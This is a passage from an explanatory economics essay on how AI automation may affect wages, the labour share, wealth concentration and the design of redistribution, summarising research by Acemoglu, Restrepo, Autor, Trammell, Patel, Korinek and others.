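Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate how the balance has changed since the Second World War. The table shows how much each effect raised or lowered the country's total wages per person.

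| United States, % a year | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| New tasks | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Growth in total wages per person | 2.5 | 1.33 |

New tasks offset displacement almost exactly in the first period, but offset only half of it in the second. Total wages per person have hardly grown since 2000, though slower productivity growth accounts for more of the slowdown than the change in tasks does.

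These estimates are indirect because Acemoglu and Restrepo don't observe tasks. They take the change in each industry's labour share, subtract the part that wages and the cost of capital can explain, and count the remainder as displacement if it is negative and as new tasks if it is positive. Because they assume competitive markets, they would also count a fall in labour share caused by higher profit margins as displacement.

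### How much work is new

Job titles offer more direct evidence. The US Census Bureau classifies the jobs people report on census forms using an index of about 30,000 titles, and its staff add a title when enough people report it. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "fingernail technician" in 2000 and "solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 60% of Americans working in 2018 had jobs whose titles were added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

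People who argue from history often quote the 60% figure, but it is probably too high. The census doesn't publish how many people hold each job title, so Autor and colleagues had to assume that all titles within an occupation are equally common. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, the method counts 5% of its workers as having new jobs, even if hardly anybody holds them. In 2026 the same team used what people had written on survey forms and found that 18.3% of workers in 2011–23 held titles introduced since 1970. The older method would have given about a third. The team deliberately kept the new count conservative, and it doesn't cover titles introduced from 1940 to 1970.

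A new job title also doesn't always mean a new activity. "Sommelier" entered the index only in 2010, though people had been recommending wine in restaurants long before. New titles usually reflect a new specialised skill, or a niche that has grown large enough to support specialists.

Not all technology creates such work. Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents since 1920 with descriptions of what each occupation produces and of the tasks its workers perform. A patented method of strengthening fingernails, for example, improves what nail technicians sell, while an automatic mail sorter does what mail handlers do. New job titles appeared in occupations whose products inventors had improved, but inventions that did the workers' tasks created no new titles and reduced employment. To check that the inventions were the cause, they traced them back to breakthroughs about twenty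 years earlier and found the same pattern.

The benefits have also become more uneven. Before 1980, much new work was in factories and offices and paid middling wages. Since then, most of it has been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. For people without a degree, the new jobs have often been in personal care and health services.

New work pays slightly more than old work, but the advantage fades. Autor and colleagues compared people with similar education in the same occupation, industry and county. Those with job titles introduced between 2000 and 2018 earned almost 5% more than those with titles that already existed in 1970. The difference was 1.6% for titles from 1980 to 2000, and it had disappeared for titles from the 1970s. They attribute this to skills that are scarce at first and lose their premium as more people learn them. The data can't rule out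 the possibility that the newest jobs are inherently better paid.

### The falling labour share

For much of the twentieth century the labour share was so stable that economists treated its constancy as a basic fact about growth. It has since fallen in many rich countries. It has fallen most steeply in the United States, by about 6 percentage points, or a tenth of its former level, since the early 2000s. Chatbots and AI agents can't have caused most of that fall, because it happened before 2020.

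Autor and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in the labour share to automation. A gradual build-up of machines would explain the fall only if capital could replace labour much more easily than most estimates suggest. But a machine that takes over a whole task can reduce the labour share quickly. Studies of industries and companies often find that the labour share falls where firms adopt new technology, though some find no effect.

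Others blame market power. Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, calculates that the normal return on capital, like pay, has fallen as a share of American income, while profits above that return have grown. If so, workers have lost out more to companies with few competitors than to machines.

Part of the decline may also come from how statisticians count income. A self-employed plumber's income is partly a wage and partly a return on his van and tools, and nobody can separate the two exactly. Acemoglu and Restrepo avoid the problem by leaving out the self-employed. Software and research are harder to leave out. National accounts used to treat spending on them as a running cost but now treat it as investment, which raises measured output and counts the increase as capital income. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020) argue that this change explains the entire long-run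 decline in the American labour share. The income is still real, but their result means that the trend depends on an accounting choice.

### What happened to the horses

The horse is the standard example of a worker that technology did make redundant. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. The blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints a passage in which the economist Wassily Leontief argued that a machine can in principle replace anyone who works by following specific instructions, and that the role of human labour would shrink as the role of horses had when tractors arrived.

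Leontief also used horses to show why high productivity offers no protection. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) questions the usual measure of labour productivity, output divided by the number of workers or hours. If a farm harvests 1,000 tonnes of grain with 100 horses, output per horse is 10 tonnes. If tractors replace 90 of the horses and the harvest stays the same, output per horse rises to 100 tonnes, even though the farmer is about to sell the last ten. Pay depends on the marginal product, and one more horse would add almost nothing to the harvest. Rising output per worker in a highly automated economy could be just as misleading.

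Tabarrok gives several reasons why people might fare better than horses did. Engines outperformed horses by a similar margin at everything horses did, so there was nothing left for horses to specialise in. Horses also couldn't use the new technology, whereas a farmer can drive a tractor and still make a living even though food has become cheap. The people who grew richer from engines didn't spend the money on things horses could provide, but the owners of AI may well spend theirs on human services.

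The tractor argument is persuasive as long as tractors need drivers. Under full automation they wouldn't, and the farmer's ability to use machines would lose its value. Tabarrok accepts that his argument could fail in other ways. His worst case is a fairly expensive robot with human-like intelligence, which would take many jobs without making society much richer. He also imagines people living mostly in virtual reality and spending their money on status goods that only AI can make. He considers both scenarios possible but unlikely.

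Horses became rare because owners stopped breeding animals whose work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. Employers don't decide how many people are born, so a similar fall in the value of human labour would leave people poor or dependent on other income, rather than shrink the population. But people, unlike horses, can own machines and vote to tax them.

### AI and jobs since 2022

American payroll records give the clearest early sign of an effect from AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data from ADP, which processes wages for millions of workers. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. Pay hardly changed, and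 the job losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

The timing makes the cause hard to establish. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compare workers within the same company, so a general slump at some firms can't explain the result. But firms short of money may have cut their most junior programmers first, with or without AI.

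Broader data from 2025 show little disruption. The Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations in the United States had changed only slightly faster since the release of ChatGPT than it did when computers and the internet spread. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) matched a survey of 25,000 workers in occupations exposed to AI with official records. They found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and ruled out an average effect of more than a percent or two. These results are consistent with the payroll study, because people in their early twenties make up a small part of the workforce and companies can stop hiring them without dismissing anybody.

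Announced layoffs suggest the same. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks them, counted about 55,000 job cuts in 2025 that American employers attributed to AI, less than 5% of all the cuts it recorded. Some employers may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may have cut jobs because of AI without saying so. American unemployment stayed below 5% throughout the year.

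A 13% relative decline in one age group is far smaller than the decline among telephone operators, and it came within three years of the technology's release. It would fit the early stage of either an ordinary wave of automation, in which the people affected eventually find other work, or full automation, since wages in models such as Korinek and Suh's rise until machines can do most tasks.

### If machines could also do the new work

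New tasks help workers in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model because they assume that people are better at them. They note that some new tasks, such as automated detection, suit machines, but leave these aside. If machines could do every new task as soon as it appeared, the point I would move along the line with N. In the example, automation had reduced the labour share to 50%, and new tasks would no longer bring it back to 60%, though invention would still make society richer.

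The history of job titles can't show how likely this is, because a new task gets a title only if people do it. Autor and colleagues say that automation has quite plausibly created new tasks for machines too, but that they can't measure them.

Past machines also left people an advantage in thinking, so those who lost physical jobs could move into work that required thought. In 1982, Leontief observed that machines had first replaced human muscle and were now taking over the work of the nervous system (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016). Nobody has yet named a third kind of work on the same scale, although one candidate is the jobs that Imas expects to survive because customers want a person.

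New skills have earned a wage premium for years because other people needed time to learn them. Once one AI system had learned a skill, its owner could run as many copies of that system as the available compute allowed. The premium for a new kind of work might then last months instead of decades, which would be too short to recover the cost of much training.

Korinek and Juelfs point out that no law of physics or economics guarantees that the pattern of the past 250 years will continue. Before the Industrial Revolution, living standards had barely changed for much of human history, and an economist who extrapolated from that record in 1750 would have failed to predict the growth that followed. They also calculate how quickly a technology can go from irrelevant to decisive. If replacing a unit of human labour cost $1 billion in its most expensive use, and that cost halved every two years,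 it would fall in about 40 years to $1,000, their example of what it might cost to keep a worker alive.

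## Who owns the machines and receives the income

If most of a country's income comes from machines, a household's income depends mainly on what it owns. Ownership matters less today, because about 60% of income is pay. The table shows how the share of income going to the poorer half of Americans would change as the share paid as wages falls. For simplicity, it assumes everyone earns the same wage.

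| Labour share | If everyone owned the same capital | If people owned capital as unequally as US wealth | If people owned capital as unequally as US company shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 31% | 30% |
| 30% | 50% | 17% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% | 4.7% | 3.5% |

According to *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026), the poorer half of U.S. households own only 2.3% of household wealth. They also own about 1% of company shares. While labour receives 60% of all income, these households live almost entirely on wages. If labour's share fell to 5%, wages could no longer make up for owning so little.

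The poorer half's income can rise even if its share of the total falls. If output grew tenfold while the labour share fell to 5%, the poorer half would be about 13% richer than at the start, even in the last column. Some replies to worries about ownership concern absolute living standards, and others concern the distribution of income.

### Piketty's claim about wealth

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate without limit until something like a war or a wasteful heir interrupts it, because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. Between 1980 and 2010, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones. Piketty thought this was because they could hire better managers and choose from more investments.

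Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They note that concentrated ownership of an asset makes incomes unequal only if the asset earns a large share of all income. For example, two companies produce 60% to 80% of America's carrots, but this hardly affects inequality. Piketty's claim therefore also requires that capital's share of income doesn't shrink as the rich accumulate more capital.

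Piketty believed that capital's share of income tends to grow, because capital and labour are gross substitutes. Most economists think the two have been gross complements, so when the rich accumulate capital, each unit earns less and wages rise, which corrects the inequality that accumulation causes.

The disagreement is over the size of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Suppose capital receives 40% of income and the amount of capital per worker doubles. Capital's share rises to 46% if σ is 1.5, which is in the range Piketty favoured, but falls to 30% if σ is 0.6. Knoblach and others (2019) reviewed 2,419 estimates for the United States, from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017, and estimated that the long-run σ for the whole economy is between 0.45 and 0.87.

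Trammell and Patel add some indirect evidence that machines cannot yet easily replace workers. Among the most advanced economies, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors mostly try to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. The leading economies have also grown at a fairly steady rate for a long time. If machines could already replace workers easily, investment alone would keep the economy growing, and each improvement in machines would permanently raise the growth rate.

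Piketty's main evidence came from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century. Both countries then had less capital relative to output than before or since, yet capital's share of income dipped instead of rising. But governments also regulated capital unusually heavily in those years. Rognlie (2014) found that the amount of capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions once he allowed for wear and changing prices and left out housing.

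### What full automation would change

The estimates of σ all describe machines that need people to build, run or repair them. If machines could do everything, including making more machines, an extra machine would be useful even without an extra worker. Trammell and Patel conclude that capital's share of income would rise towards 100%, as it does in Restrepo's model. Saving by the rich would no longer raise wages or lower returns much, so it would no longer correct inequality.

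This conclusion assumes that the number of machines can grow without any other input becoming scarce. If land or minerals became scarce, returns on machines would fall, but the lost income would go to the owners of land and minerals rather than to workers.

It also assumes that people keep finding uses for what machines produce. In the interview with Patel and Imas, Trammell said that if people tired of machine-made goods quickly enough, prices would fall faster than output grew, and capital's share could shrink. Something similar has happened with computing. The number of transistors in the world has grown perhaps a trillionfold, but the share of the economy spent on computing has declined, according to research by Charles Jones that Patel cites. AI may be reversing this. Patel notes that an H100 chip rents for more than it did three years ago, even though there are now far more chips, and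 better ones.

### What Americans own

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital, and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

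The coefficient could be even higher, because rich and poor people own different kinds of assets. In 2023 the richest 1% of Americans owned 54% of households' shares in listed companies, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the poorer half owned 1%. That implies a coefficient of at least about 0.9. The richest 1% still owned more than half in October 2026, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026).

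Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel consider an ordinary house a poor investment for an automated economy because it doesn't help make chips, robots or energy. The land under it may not make it a much better investment. The price of a typical American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of a house's value must come from the building and from being near other people. Trammell and Patel expect both to become less valuable. But if people spend much of their new wealth on human company, as Imas expects, being near others could stay valuable.

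### How a lead grows

Suppose two people each have $1 million invested at 10% a year after inflation. One reinvests the whole return, while the other spends half of it each year.

| Years | Reinvests everything | Spends half | First person's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| 25 | $10.8 million | $3.4 million | 76% |
| 50 | $117 million | $11.5 million | 91% |
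| 100 | $13.8 billion | $132 million | 99% |

The person who spends half their income is never poor, and is 132 times as rich after a century. Different returns have a similar effect. If both people reinvested all their income, but one earned 10% and the other 8%, the one earning 10% would own 86% of the total after 100 years.

This can happen even if only some rich people are keen savers. If people who reinvest all their returns began with only 1% of all wealth, and everyone else spent half their returns, the savers would own just over half of all wealth after 100 years. In the interview, Imas objected that people usually want wealth for what it can buy, including admiration, and that past tycoons built libraries. Patel replied that a few exceptions would be enough, because their part of the economy would grow fastest. He cited Mark Zuckerberg, who could take his wealth out of Meta and spend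 it but prefers to let the company build more data centres.

Large fortunes have rarely grown like this for long, because heirs spent them, foundations gave them away, and founders of new companies overtook them. Trammell and Patel think all three could become less common. AI could start the new companies, and trusts could stop heirs from spending the capital. A family that did squander its fortune could never earn it back by working. Trammell and Patel argue that a worldwide progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. The economist Brian Albrecht disputes this.

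Returns may also differ because many young companies are open only to large investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% recently. Trammell and Patel attribute this to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value and that companies may have to keep secret. Trammell sounded less worried in the interview, and guessed that investing in the whole economy would keep getting easier in the long run.

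### Young people and poor countries

Wages let people who start with nothing build up capital. Someone who saves $6,000 a year for 40 years at a return of 5% ends up with about $725,000. An heir who starts with $1 million and reinvests everything at the same return has about $7 million by then, roughly ten times as much.

If automation cuts wages so far that the worker can save only $600 a year, but raises the return to 20%, she ends up with $4.4 million, six times as much as before. The higher return makes her rich but doesn't help her catch up with the heir, who has $1.5 billion, more than 300 times as much.

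Sachs and Kotlikoff describe a gloomier possibility in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012). In their model, machines replace young unskilled workers, who then have less money to save or spend on training. The next generation inherits an economy with less capital and fewer skills, so its wages fall further, and each generation can end up worse off than its parents. This result depends on the assumption that young people's savings fund investment. If the owners of machines reinvested their profits, capital could keep growing even if the young saved nothing.

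Older Americans are already pulling ahead of the young in wealth. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that the wealth of the youngest families fell between 2022 and 2025, while rising share prices helped make families headed by someone over 75 the richest group. Falling wages don't seem to be the cause. The Federal Reserve's report on the survey, *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), found that median family income rose 7% after inflation and income inequality fell slightly.

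Poor countries have also used labour to catch up. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, largely by importing equipment and know-how that make their workers more productive. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) point out that this would stop working if machines could easily replace labour.

If capital receives 40% of income, a standard formula implies that a country with the same technology as a rich one but a twentieth as much capital per person would have 30% of its income per person. A machine would also earn about six times as much in the poorer country, because there are fewer machines per worker, and this would attract investors. Under full automation, a machine would earn about the same in either country. Investors would then have no special reason to choose the poorer one, and its income per person would be only 5% of the rich country's.

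Oil or minerals might help some countries, but Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at only about 5%, and foreigners own much of the resources in poor countries. In the interview with Patel, Trammell suggested that poor countries start buying shares in AI supply chains now, perhaps through government funds, and keep training people in case AI develops slowly. Imas thought that freely available AI models might let some countries skip a stage of development, as Nigeria did with mobile banking, which became more common there than in Germany.

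### Cheap goods for people who own nothing

Ben Thompson replies to Trammell and Patel in *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery. He argues that if robots can do every job, they can provide everyone with food, clothing and any service they want, so it may not matter who owns the robots. His argument is about absolute living standards, so it doesn't contradict the prediction that wealth will become extremely unequal. Trammell and Patel also accept that wages could be very high in absolute terms.

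Lower prices still help only people who have some money. Suppose the necessities of life cost $20,000 a year and machines cut this to $200. A person could then live on a 5% return from $4,000 of savings, but a quarter of Americans have no net savings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, makes this point against the investor Garry Tan, who wanted to rely on open markets. Goods could become cheaper and better, but people with neither capital nor useful labour would still starve unless somebody supported them.

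However, supporting them could cost the rich very little. If output per person grew a hundredfold, 1% of it would be enough to give everyone today's average income. The money would buy less than that suggests if rents rose with output, since machines can't make more land.

People also disagree about whether extreme inequality would be bad if nobody were poor. Mowshowitz would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth even if other people owned galaxies. He cites a review of studies that found economic inequality doesn't necessarily harm well-being or mental health, though the studies could only cover the much smaller inequalities that exist today. He does worry that the very rich can turn wealth into political power. Ben Thompson thinks happiness depends heavily on comparison with others, and social media has made people feel worse off by showing them how the rich live. But he doesn't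 think envy justifies strict controls on capital.

### Pension funds and index funds

Broad share ownership is one response to inequality. If ordinary people own shares in the companies that own the machines, they receive part of the income that used to go to wages. Index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list, let small savers do this cheaply. Ownership of investment funds among middle-income American households rose from 46% in 2005 to 59% in 2025, according to the Investment Company Institute's *Funds Democratize Investing in the United States*. Counting retirement accounts, 62% of Americans owned some shares in 2025, according to Gallup's *What Percentage of Americans Own Stock?* A newer Gallup figure, reported by the radio station KBEW 98 Country, is 58% for April 2026.

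Shares also made up a record 33% of Americans' wealth at the end of 2025. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) concludes that the stock market's AI boom is therefore enriching Americans more than usual.

But many people own very little. *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (Beren, 2026) gives a median holding of $12,600 for the bottom half in 2022. At a 5% return, that pays $630 a year. If automation made shares pay ten times as much, it would pay $6,300, which would help but wouldn't replace a salary.

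Some figures make ownership look more concentrated than it is. Liverance (2026), in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5*, reports that the top tenth of Americans own 88% of household shares, but this figure leaves out retirement accounts, where much of the middle class has its investments. The Federal Reserve counts pension rights in total wealth, of which the richest 1% hold 32.5%. That is far less than their share of the stock market, but still the highest since records began in 1989.

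Index funds may also miss part of the growth in AI. Trammell and Patel wrote that American savers couldn't invest directly in Elon Musk's xAI through their retirement plans, although the sultan of Oman could. That example soon became outdated. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, SpaceX and xAI went public together around June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November.

Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public, so its earlier investors had already received the gains up to that point. It was due to join the Nasdaq 100 index on 21 December (Business Standard, *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes*, 2026). JPMorgan expected funds tracking the index to buy more than $12 billion of its shares, which is only about 1% of the company. Funds tracking the S&P 500 can't buy any until late 2027 at the earliest (FitzGerald, *Anthropic Just Went Public at $1.5 Trillion*,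 2026). Existing funds can spread ownership only among people who have something to invest, but governments could give shares to people who have none.

### Competition between AI companies

Competition might pass the gains from AI to its users instead of its makers. In the interview with Patel, Imas said that electricity companies supply something everybody needs but most of the benefit goes to their customers, while social media companies kept much of the profit. Imas thinks AI could resemble electricity if freely available models stay only six to nine months behind the best ones. Investors in an ordinary index fund would then receive much of the gain, because companies in every industry would be using AI.

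Some historical evidence supports this. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth made possible by railways went to people who bought and sold the goods carried by rail, not to railway owners or engineers. Nordhaus (2004) estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001.

Competition raises living standards by lowering prices, and it reduces inequality by limiting the fortunes of AI companies' owners. But it removes only rent, the profit above a normal return, and investors would still earn a normal return on data centres, robots and factories. In Restrepo's model, which assumes perfect competition, the labour share of income still falls towards zero. Competition could therefore prevent a few AI companies from receiving most of the income without giving any of it to people who own no capital.

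Strong competition could also tempt AI companies to neglect safety. Trammell pointed out that a dominant company doesn't have to create a few enormous fortunes, because millions of people could own its shares.

### Human work, property and control

Ben Thompson also doubts that people would run out of valuable work. He expects them to prefer human art, companionship and conversation, and to keep forming shared interests around other people instead of machines. He argues that if envy survives in a world of plenty, so will the desire for other people, and that this desire will create jobs. Those jobs could raise living standards and reduce inequality by giving people without capital something to sell. But his main example is podcasting, where one person can entertain millions at almost no extra cost, so a few stars may earn most of the money. That risk is lower in the teaching and nursing jobs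 that Imas has in mind.

He also finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything while people still control it under the property laws of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of such AI, or that great abundance would change their ideas about who should own what.

Mowshowitz calls it basic maths that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he rejects several unstated ones. These include that people will survive, keep most of the world's capital and make sensible decisions about it, even though AI would be far more capable than they are. Another is that governments and AI will respect human property claims indefinitely, however large those claims become. Trammell and Patel do discuss threats to democracy and say they only want to explore what follows if AI makes capital the main source of growth.

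These objections cast doubt on the prediction that today's richest families will inherit nearly everything, but they give no reason to think ordinary people would do better. Mowshowitz thinks it would be hard for AI systems to do business if the law didn't let them own anything. If they could own things and reinvested everything they earned, their wealth would outgrow that of human owners, just as the saver's outgrew the spender's. People could keep every dollar they had and still end up with a tiny share of the world's wealth.

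## What sharing output does to the reason to work

If machines produced most output and few people owned them, a government could share out some of the income so that everyone had enough to live on. An old objection is that sharing removes the reason to work. Suppose 100 people pool everything they produce and divide it equally. Someone who works late and adds $100 to the pool gets back only $1. Few people would work late for $1, and since everyone faces the same choice, the pool shrinks.

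The objection that sharing output weakens the reason to work is strong when people produce everything, but weaker when machines produce most of it, because a society can then share the machines' output and let workers keep their wages. People may still work less because they are richer and want more leisure (the income effect). But an extra hour of work pays as much as before, so there is no substitution effect, in which people work fewer hours because a tax makes an extra hour pay less. This assumes the government can collect the machine income without discouraging anyone from building machines.

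### How far hours would fall

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, use a standard model of how long people choose to work, which can be used to compare the two effects. Under log utility of consumption, a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to everyone, so an extra dollar is worth less to the rich. An elasticity of 1 here means that the burden of an extra hour grows in proportion to the hours already worked. With these two assumptions, hours equal the after-tax wage divided by consumption in their formula. The table sets the wage at 1 and measures hours as a multiple of what people work when they have no other income.

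| Arrangement | Payment to each person | Share of an extra hour's pay that the worker keeps | Hours | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 100 people pool everything | An equal share of the pool | 1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Shared machine income | 1 | 100% | 0.62 | 1.62 |
| Shared machine income and a 50% wage tax | 1 | 50% | 0.41 | 1.21 |
| Ten times as much machine income | 10 | 100% | 0.10 | 10.10 |

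People in the pool work and consume a tenth as much as before. They would all be better off if everyone worked full time, but nobody gains by doing so alone. People who receive a large machine income work just as little but consume about a hundred times as much.

In this model, a payment equal to a full-time wage cuts hours from 1 to 0.62 through the income effect alone. Adding a 50% wage tax cuts them to 0.41. A benefit that started at the same amount and shrank by 50 cents for every dollar earned would also cut hours to 0.41, because it too would halve the reward for an extra hour. Without the payment, the tax would leave hours at 1, because it makes work less rewarding but also makes people poorer, and the two effects cancel out.

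Hours worked here depend only on the size of the payment relative to the wage. If both rose to 10, people would work 0.62 again. Sharing therefore reduces work most when machine income outgrows wages, as it does in Restrepo's model. These hours are illustrations, not forecasts, and Growiec and colleagues note that trials of cash payments have generally found limited effects on work.

### What the lost hours would cost

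If people produce 1% of output and machines the rest, a 90% fall in hours worked reduces output by only 0.9%. If people produce half, the same fall reduces output by 45%, and by more if the machines need people to run them. Today's economy is closer to the second case, but the first applies in the very long run if Restrepo is right about the labour share.

Machine income also limits how large the payment can be. It can fund a payment of ten times a full-time wage to everyone only if machines produce at least ten elevenths of what the economy would make with everybody working full time. At that share, the payment cuts hours to a tenth of full time, which lowers output by 8%. If machines produce half, the payment can be at most one full-time wage per person, and a payment of that size lowers output by 19%.

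Output can fall without waste when people choose to work less. Someone who keeps her whole wage and still turns down an hour's work must value the free hour more than what the wage would buy. Korinek and Juelfs therefore don't count it as a distortion if people give up jobs they did only because they needed the income. A wage tax does cause waste. Suppose an hour of work is worth $20 to an employer and a worker would do it for $15. With a 50% tax, she would keep only $10 even if the employer paid the full $20, so she turns down a job that would have benefited them both without the tax.

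### The trade-off between equality and effort

Governments tax wages despite this waste because some people earn far more than others. Korinek and Lockwood give a formula for the best compromise in terms of the labour wedge, τ, which is the share of an hour's value that taxes on wages and consumption take together. If a worker pays 20% tax on $100 of earnings and shops add a 25% sales tax, the remaining $80 buys goods worth $64 before tax, so the wedge is 36%. The formula is

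τ ÷ (1 − τ) = −cov(u′, y) ÷ [(1 + ε) × E(u′) × E(y)]

In this formula, y is a person's earnings, u′ is what an extra dollar is worth to that person, and E is the average over everybody. The covariance, cov(u′, y), is negative if high earners value an extra dollar less than low earners do. The larger this difference, the more a government gains by moving money from high earners to low earners, and the higher the best tax. The elasticity ε measures how strongly hours respond to pay. If ε is higher, taxes discourage more work, so the best tax is lower.

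Suppose half of all workers earn 1, the other half earn 9, and the government shares the tax revenue equally. With log utility and an ε of 1, the formula gives a wedge of about 20%. If each person also receives a machine income of 100, high earners are still richer, but only by a few per cent, so an extra dollar is worth nearly the same to everyone. The best wedge falls to about 1.5%, even if people keep earning as much as before. Sharing machine income equally removes most of the reason for taxing wages.

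The direction of this change is more reliable than the exact rates. If hours didn't respond to pay at all (ε = 0), taxing wages would discourage nobody from working, and a government that gave everyone's welfare equal weight would equalise incomes completely. Yet in the example without machine income, the formula gives a wedge of only 31% in that case.

### Who would stop working first

Korinek and Juelfs ask who should work if the aim is to maximise society's total welfare. They find that as machine output grows, society should phase out work gradually, starting with the people who produce least and enjoy their jobs least. An hour of leisure is worth as much to a slow worker as to a fast one, but society gives up less output when the slow worker takes it. Many welfare systems do the opposite and push people with low productivity into work.

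In their model, even the first hour of work takes away leisure that people value, so some people stop working. In Korinek and Lockwood's version, hours shrink but never reach zero. With log utility, the lowest wage someone will accept rises in proportion to her other income above bare subsistence. If she would work for $50 a day when she had $100 a day above subsistence, she would want $500 a day when she had $1,000. At that point, a cashier who could earn $80 a day would stop working, while a surgeon who could earn $2,000 would continue.

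The ideal plan gives everyone the same consumption but assigns more work to more productive people, so the surgeon ends up worse off than the cashier. A surgeon who could hide her ability would hide it. Korinek and Juelfs acknowledge that the plan leaves out problems of incentives and information. But if everyone received the same machine income and kept their own wages, the cashier would still choose to stop working before the surgeon did, and nobody would need to know how able either of them was.

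Job satisfaction can change the order in which people should stop working. Some people like their work so much that they should continue even if it produces nothing of value to anyone else. Korinek and Juelfs think most people are not in this position, and cite a Gallup survey in which nearly 85% of employees worldwide were not engaged in their work. They infer that disengaged workers would accept less than their full wage as compensation for losing their jobs. That inference seems hasty, because someone can be bored at work and still be unhappier without it.

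### Should payments depend on working?

Governments could make payments conditional on work. According to Korinek and Juelfs, this makes sense only if work has benefits that workers don't take into account. Some of these benefits, such as friendships among colleagues or a more stable society, go to other people. Others go to the workers themselves, who may not realise how much they depend on a daily routine. If an hour of someone's work is worth $3 to other people and she overlooks $2 of benefit to herself, the best subsidy is $5 an hour. If her commute also costs other drivers $1 in delays, the best subsidy falls to $4. If such harms are larger than the overlooked benefits, the government should tax work instead.

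Without such benefits, a work requirement can be very wasteful. With a payment of 10, requiring full-time work in return would raise output by 9%, but it would leave people as badly off as if they had kept their free time and lost a third of their consumption. With a payment of 1, the requirement would raise output by 24%, and the harm to workers would be equivalent to losing 9% of their consumption.

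The case for supporting work therefore rests largely on how much people need it for reasons other than money. Susskind (2023) reports in *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* that Acemoglu doubts redistribution on any scale could give people the kind of purpose that work does. Some of the best-known evidence comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village where the flax mill closed at the start of the Great Depression. By 1932, three quarters of the families had nobody in work. Researchers found that people borrowed fewer library books, left political parties and walked more slowly. Later studies found that unemployment makes people much less satisfied with life, even after allowing for their loss of income.

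Marinescu points out in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article* that job loss also raises mortality. She thinks governments could replace lost income more easily than lost meaning. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) think that if human labour were no longer scarce, social organisation and democratic stability would be threatened, as well as the distribution of income. If they are right, each person's work helps to protect everyone else, and that benefit could justify subsidising work.

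It is hard to know how much of this harm comes from not working and how much from being unemployed in a society that expects people to work. Korinek and Juelfs note that retirement makes people happier on average, even though retirees don't work. Retirees have a respected place in society and customs that help them fill their time. In a survey of 17 rich countries that Susskind cites, only 25% of adults mentioned their work when asked what gave their lives meaning. The economist Betsey Stevenson, quoted by the University of Michigan's Ford School, says that most American workers don't get meaning from their jobs and that connections with other people matter more. She also says that people in richer countries report less sense of purpose, but countries differ in so many ways that this is weak evidence about work.

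A government that wants to support work could subsidize wages, as the United States does with the Earned Income Tax Credit. A subsidy raises the reward for working and leaves the choice to the worker. In the example with a payment of 1, a 50% subsidy would raise hours from 0.62 to 0.72. A government could also require companies to hire a certain number of people for every million dollars of profit or pay a penalty. Companies would then pay workers up to the amount of the penalty, even workers they had no use for. Korinek and Juelfs note that companies would have a reason to make these jobs pleasant, because people will accept lower pay for work they enjoy.

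A job guarantee goes further, because the state employs anyone who can't find work. Susskind argues that the choice between a job guarantee and a universal basic income depends on whether people can find meaning outside work. If they can't, replacing their income isn't enough. But guaranteed jobs may not provide meaning either. Marinescu describes the philosopher John Danaher's worry that people lose their sense of achievement when what they do no longer affects the world. Someone whose guaranteed job could be done better by a machine might feel that loss.

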